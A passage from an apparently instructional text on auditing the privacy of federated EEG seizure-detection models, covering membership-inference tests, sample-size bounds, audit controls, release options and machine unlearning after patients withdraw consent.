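Sun and colleagues sort privacy methods for brain-computer interfaces into four grades of strength. Grade 1 limits direct exposure with measures such as access control and removing names. Grade 2 isolates parts of the process and usually includes federated learning, secure aggregation and trusted hardware. Grade 3 adds statistical noise, as differential privacy does. Grade 4 uses strong cryptography, including homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute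 a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another.

A higher grade doesn't always protect better against a particular leak. Homomorphic encryption is in grade 4, but a model trained on encrypted updates and then released in readable form reveals as much about its training data as one trained without encryption. Differential privacy, in grade 3, limits that leak. The distinction between grades 2 and 4 can also be misleading, since masking, in grade 2, and homomorphic encryption can give the server the same sum. Sun and colleagues say the grades depend on the situation, so a hospital should start with the leak it wants to stop.

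| Leak | Secure aggregation (grade 2) | Trusted hardware (grade 2) | Differential privacy (grade 3) | Homomorphic encryption (grade 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server reads one client's update | Stops it, unless too many clients collude | Stops it while the hardware is secure | Limits what the update reveals, if the client adds the noise | Stops it while the key is secret |
| The summed update reveals a trial or a rare case | No protection | Stops it if only the final model leaves the enclave | Limits it for the unit protected | No protection once someone decrypts the sum |
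| The finished model reveals who was in the training data | No protection | No protection once the model is released | Limits it for the unit protected | No protection once the model is readable |
| A new person's embedding reveals their identity or traits | No protection | Helps only while the embedding stays in the enclave | Helps only with noise on the embedding itself | Helps only while the embedding stays encrypted |
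| A shared recording identifies its owner | No protection | Helps only while the recording stays in the enclave | Helps only with noise on the recording, at a high cost | Helps only while the recording stays encrypted |

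## Auditing a complete system: a worked example

Suppose the four hospitals from the earlier examples have finished their seizure detector, and the fifth clinic asks for a copy. The hospitals have EEG from 600 people with epilepsy, 150 at each site. Before training, each hospital set aside 50 randomly chosen patients, which left 400 for training and 200 for testing. All numbers about the five sites are illustrative.

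The auditor lists what leaves each site, names the possible attackers, chooses a test for each leak, sets the pass marks, runs the tests and decides on release. The auditor must set the pass marks before seeing the results, because a team that has spent a year on a model can usually find a reason to accept a disappointing result.

### From the inventory to the pass marks

The hospitals use secure aggregation, so the server sees only the sum of their updates.

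| What leaves | Possible attacker | Test | Pass mark (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summed update, every round | The server's operator | Reconstruct EEG windows and match them to patients | No more correct matches than an average EEG window gives |
| The merged model, every round | One of the hospitals | Membership test on the other hospitals' patients | Same as for the finished model |
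| The finished model | Staff at the fifth clinic, or a thief | Membership test on the training patients | The attack finds under 15% of members when it wrongly flags 5% of non-members |
| Models adapted to the clinic's patients | The software supplier | None, because the clinic stops sending them | Nothing leaves |
| Device logs | The hosting company | Search for times and accounts that point to a patient | No entries about single patients |

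Taking the inventory is enough to fix one leak without a test. Under the clinic's support contract, every adapted model would have been uploaded to the supplier, although the supplier doesn't need these models and each one holds lasting information about its patient.

The detector must also be useful, so the hospitals require it to find at least 70% of seizures in the patients they set aside, with no more than two false alarms a day.

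To choose the membership mark, the hospitals can ask how much an attacker would learn about one person. If an attack flags that person as a member, then

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{true positive rate}}{\text{false positive rate}} .$$

Suppose an employer thinks there is a 10% chance that an employee was in the training data, or odds of 1 to 9. If an attack with a true positive rate of 15% and a false positive rate of 5% flags the employee, the odds triple to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. With rates of 40% and 1%, the chance would rise to 82%. Since everyone in the training data has epilepsy, each figure is also the employer's estimate of the chance that the employee has it. The hospitals should decide with patients' representatives whether 25% is acceptable, since that is not a statistical question.

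### How many people a test needs

If an attack fails on all $n$ people in a test, its true success rate $p$ may still be above zero. The chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that still fits the result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} .$$

| People tested, with no successes | Highest true rate that still fits |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
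| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The same calculation applies to false accusations. With 30 non-members, one false accusation is a rate of 3.3%, and zero is still consistent with a true rate of 9.5%, so the group is too small to measure a false positive rate of 1%. The hospitals use 5% because they have only 200 non-members. They use 100 of these to choose the attack and its threshold, and keep the other 100 for the final test, along with 100 members.

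The pass mark applies to the upper confidence limit. If the attack finds eight of the 100 members, the limit is 14% and the model passes. If it finds nine, the limit is just over 15% and the model fails. If the rule instead passed any model without a statistically significant leak, a leaky model could pass because the test was small. For example, an attack that found two of ten members would not differ significantly from guessing, which would find 5%, yet its true rate could be as high as 51%.

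Even meeting this mark doesn't guarantee that the odds at most triple. Five false accusations among 100 non-members are consistent with a true false-accusation rate as low as 2%, in which case the attack would be more informative than the measured 5% rate implies.

Counting windows instead of people makes the test look much larger than it is. With $n$ people, $m$ windows each and a correlation of $\rho$ between the scores of two windows from the same person, the windows give as precise an average as this many independent ones:

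$$\frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho} .$$

If 20 people contribute 1,000 windows each and windows from the same person have a correlation of 0.5, the 20,000 windows provide about as much information as 40 independent ones. In their audit of ECG encoders, Wang and colleagues avoided treating windows as independent by giving each person one score. For the attacks that used only scores, this was the average score of the person's 50 highest-scoring windows.

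### Controls

An attack can score well for reasons other than a leak. The hospitals' 200 non-members come from the same wards and devices as the members, so the attack can't succeed just by recognising an amplifier. If a hospital changed its equipment partway through, the auditor should also match members and non-members by device.

Tests of what embeddings reveal need the same separation. The attacker trains on some patients and tries to infer the traits of others. If the same patients appeared in both sets, the attacker could succeed by recognizing a person rather than inferring the trait.

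Shuffling the embeddings shows how well an attack does when they carry no information about the specific window. Tai used several kinds of shuffle. One reassigned embeddings at random among all the windows. Another reassigned them only among windows from the same person, which keeps information about who the person is but breaks the link to their brain activity at that moment. If an attack on sleep stages did equally well after the second shuffle, it would be relying on information about the person rather than the sleep stage.

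The attacker should also know the defence. Tai added noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to embeddings and let one attacker multiply each coordinate by

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2} ,$$

where $s^2$ is the coordinate's usual variance. With a noise variance of 4, a coordinate of variance 4 keeps half its weight and one of variance 0.25 keeps about 6%, so the attacker relies on the coordinates that the noise damaged least. At the strongest noise, this raised accuracy at telling sleep from wake by 1.8 percentage points. The gain is small, but retraining an attacker on a defence's output can matter far more, as the REAN results for ECG showed.

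The auditor also needs a case where the attack should work. The hospitals could deliberately overtrain a copy of the detector on 40 patients until it memorises their data. If the membership attack fails on that copy too, its failure on the real detector is not evidence that the detector protects patients' privacy.

### Audits that pass when they should fail

A system can probably pass a privacy audit most easily if the audit uses a weak attacker. Attacks on medical images failed against ordinary federated training until Hatamizadeh and colleagues built one that tracked the changing normalisation statistics. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, found a similar problem in tests of whether image and language models had forgotten some of their training data. Most earlier tests used the same attacker for every example and overstated the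 protection, because attackers tailored to each example did much better.

An auditor can tell more reliably whether a patient was in the training data by using a separate confidence threshold for each patient. In an invented example, Carla's EEG is easy to classify, and the detector's average confidence on it is 0.90 if she was in the training data and 0.80 if she wasn't. David's is harder to classify, with averages of 0.60 and 0.50. At these averages, a shared threshold of 0.70 labels Carla as a training patient and David as an outsider whether or not they were in the data, so it is right in two of the four possible cases. Separate thresholds of 0.85 for Carla and 0.55 for David are right in all four. To find such thresholds, the auditor can train 64 copies of the detector, each on a random half of the patients, so that each patient is in the training data for about 32 copies and absent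 from the rest.

An untrained model also passes the privacy tests, because it has not been trained on anyone's data. In one of Tai's tests, heavy noise cut the AUC of a membership attack from 0.556 to 0.512, but it also cut the classifier's accuracy from 97.7% to 33.3%. The auditor should therefore run the privacy tests on the exact model that passed the usefulness test.

Splitting the data randomly by window can make both tests misleading. If the hospitals had set aside windows instead of patients, the detector would have looked more accurate than it is on new people. The membership test would also have looked reassuring, because its "non-members" would be other windows from the training patients. The detector might respond similarly to both sets because it was trained on data from all of these patients, and the attack would then score near 0.5.

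A privacy budget can pass an audit because it protects the wrong unit. An epsilon that looks strict for one five-second window may guarantee almost nothing to a patient who contributes many windows.

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, arranges the relevant factors in a pyramid with epsilon at the top and describes common "privacy hazards". Nextgov's *NIST issues guidance on a mathematical approach to data privacy* (2023), which covers the draft, explains that a strong epsilon depends on the layers below it, including a correct algorithm. An auditor who receives only a value of epsilon should ask what unit it protects, whether it covers every training run, and whether the hospital also used patients' data in steps that added no noise, such as scaling the signals.

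Averages can hide a few badly exposed patients. Suppose the attack finds eight of 100 members, which is a pass, but those eight include six of the ten infants in the group. In NIST's announcement of the guidelines, co-author Gary Howarth warns that small groups tend to stand out and may need more noise. The auditor should report results for such groups separately, even though ten infants are too few for a precise rate.

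### Deciding on release

The hospitals test three ways of giving the clinic access. All the results in the table are illustrative.

| Option | Seizures found | Members found, of 100 | Upper limit | Where a new patient's EEG goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the original model | 80% | 30 | 38% | Nowhere |
| Send a model trained with an epsilon of 4 per patient | 48% | 5 | 10% | Nowhere |
| Keep the original model on a hospital server and return only alarms | 74% | 8 | 14% | To the server |

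The original model fails on privacy. A contract could forbid the clinic from attacking it, but wouldn't stop someone who stole the clinic's copy. An attacker does no better than guessing against the model trained with noise, but that model misses more than half of the seizures. It isn't safe either, because patients might be hurt during a seizure that nobody noticed.

An auditor can judge a defence by Tai's rule, deciding beforehand how useful the system must remain and how much the leak must shrink. A defence has to meet both conditions. In Tai's test on sleep data, the best noise setting that kept the classifier useful lowered the membership AUC from 0.585 to 0.581. The rule required a drop of 0.03, so the defence failed even though the classifier remained useful.

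Keeping the model on a server meets both marks, but moves some of the risk to the clinic's patients. This is a good argument against the option, because a patient's EEG reveals more about them than membership in the training set reveals about a training patient. In its favor, new patients can be told about the server and refuse, whereas the 400 training patients can't recall a model once it has been released, and the hospitals can switch the server off.

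If one of the hospitals runs the server under medical confidentiality, the third option is best. That hospital should delete each recording after scoring it and allow no more queries than the auditor allowed the attacker in the test. The clinic should keep its usual monitoring for patients who refuse and for times when the connection fails. If the server belongs to a company that wants to keep the EEG for other models, the hospitals should refuse the release. Howarth's view of differential privacy, that there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness," applies to the whole decision.

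### When a patient withdraws

If one of the training patients later withdraws consent, their hospital can delete the recordings that day, but the detector has already learned from them. Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI*, note that nobody has yet tested in law whether Europe's right to erasure extends to a trained model's parameters. They recommend full retraining for small models, and for high-risk models where it is practical.

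Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen data from a model without full retraining. Porter and colleagues regard approximate methods as a way to reduce risk, but say these may be inadequate when someone withdraws consent. The seizure detector is small, so the hospitals should retrain it without the patient's data.

Retraining a federated model requires the other hospitals to take part again. Ong and Chan note that some may be unwilling because of the cost and the added privacy risk. They propose Maverick, a system in which the hospital that received the request does the unlearning alone. Other methods roll the model back using stored checkpoints or logs of updates, but *Dual asymmetric momentum improves federated class unlearning in edge systems* cautions that these records may not exist. In this example they don't, because secure aggregation hid each hospital's updates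 from the server. Storing individual updates would create the collection that the masks were meant to prevent.

Unlearning can also expose the person who asked for it. *Retaliatory Attacks Against Federated Unlearning via Data Leakage* (Sheng, Bao and Wang, 2026) describes a membership attack that exploits the unlearning process and lets another client reconstruct the removed data. Someone with versions of the detector from before and after a withdrawal could compare them to look for changes. The hospitals could process several withdrawals together so that a change doesn't point to one patient, but each patient would then wait longer. They should also confirm who sent each request and track how the model changes, as AIhub's *Does federated unlearning in AI improve data privacy* (2026) suggests.

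### What unlearning tests can show

The auditor should compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the withdrawn data. If no attacker can tell the two models apart, the unlearning method has worked. A good detector finds seizures in people it has never seen, so poor performance on the patient's EEG isn't evidence of forgetting.

*Modular Machine Unlearning for Seizure Detection Using SISA Framework and Influence Functions* (Aravinth, Jai Karaneesh and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a test can get this wrong. The study used recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of people and dogs. One of its methods, SISA, divides the patients into groups called shards, trains a model on each and combines the predictions. When a patient withdraws, only the model for that patient's shard needs retraining. This can remove the patient's influence exactly, but each model learns from fewer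 patients.

Removing a patient's data from a model means little if the model has barely learned to detect seizures. With all 12 patients in one shard, accuracy was 90.4% but the AUC was 0.495, no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.666 with two shards and 0.550 with four.

Their other method estimates how the removed data shifted the parameters and tries to reverse the shift. After this, one network detected 33.3% of seizures, down from 97.1%. The researchers present the drop as successful forgetting, but a detector that misses two-thirds of seizures is more likely to be damaged than to have forgotten only the removed data. They ran no membership attack, so the study doesn't show that either method protects a patient's privacy.

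In *Balancing privacy and performance*, Ahmad, Tao and colleagues (2026) ran membership attacks before and after unlearning on two datasets, PPG-DaLiA (pulse recordings) and MHEALTH (mobile-health data). Methods that update the model directly scaled better than deleting or altering the data, but their risk of leakage varied. *Federated Unlearning for Human Activity Recognition* (2024) describes an earlier method for wearables, which trains the model until its predictions on the forgotten data resemble those on unrelated data. That could help against a simple membership test, but a model retrained without the forgotten data would not necessarily make such predictions.

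The strongest federated results here come from images. After *FedCARE* (2026) removed selected examples from a model trained on CIFAR-10, a membership attack scored 50.38%, close to guessing. Accuracy on the remaining data was 82.21%, compared with 82.52% after retraining. This is a good average result, but a few examples could still be exposed.

Hayes and colleagues found that two leading unlearning methods increased leakage for more than half of the training examples that nobody had asked to remove. After a withdrawal, the hospitals should therefore repeat the membership test on the remaining patients as well.

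### When a hospital leaves or the model changes

*Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) distinguishes removing part of a client's data, as when a patient withdraws, from removing everything the client contributed. If one of the four hospitals leaves, the other three have to remove the influence of 100 training patients. Continuing to train without that hospital may not be enough. Porter and colleagues cite a study of prostate scans in which the model kept much of its performance on the removed data after simple fine-tuning, but performed substantially worse on it after full retraining.

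The hospitals could have prepared for this by training four separate models and averaging their predictions. A departing hospital would then take its model with it. But each model would have learned from only 100 patients, and would probably reveal more about them than a shared model does.

A register of every released copy makes later changes easier. Because the hospitals kept the detector on a server, they can replace it once and record the change. If they had sent out the weights, they would also have to trace the clinic's copy and every version the clinic had adapted to a patient.

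Each retrained detector needs a new audit with the same pass marks, and the audit should assume that the attacker has the previous version. Adding the 200 set-aside patients to the training data could improve the detector, but it would leave no non-members for the membership test. The hospitals should therefore recruit and set aside new patients first.
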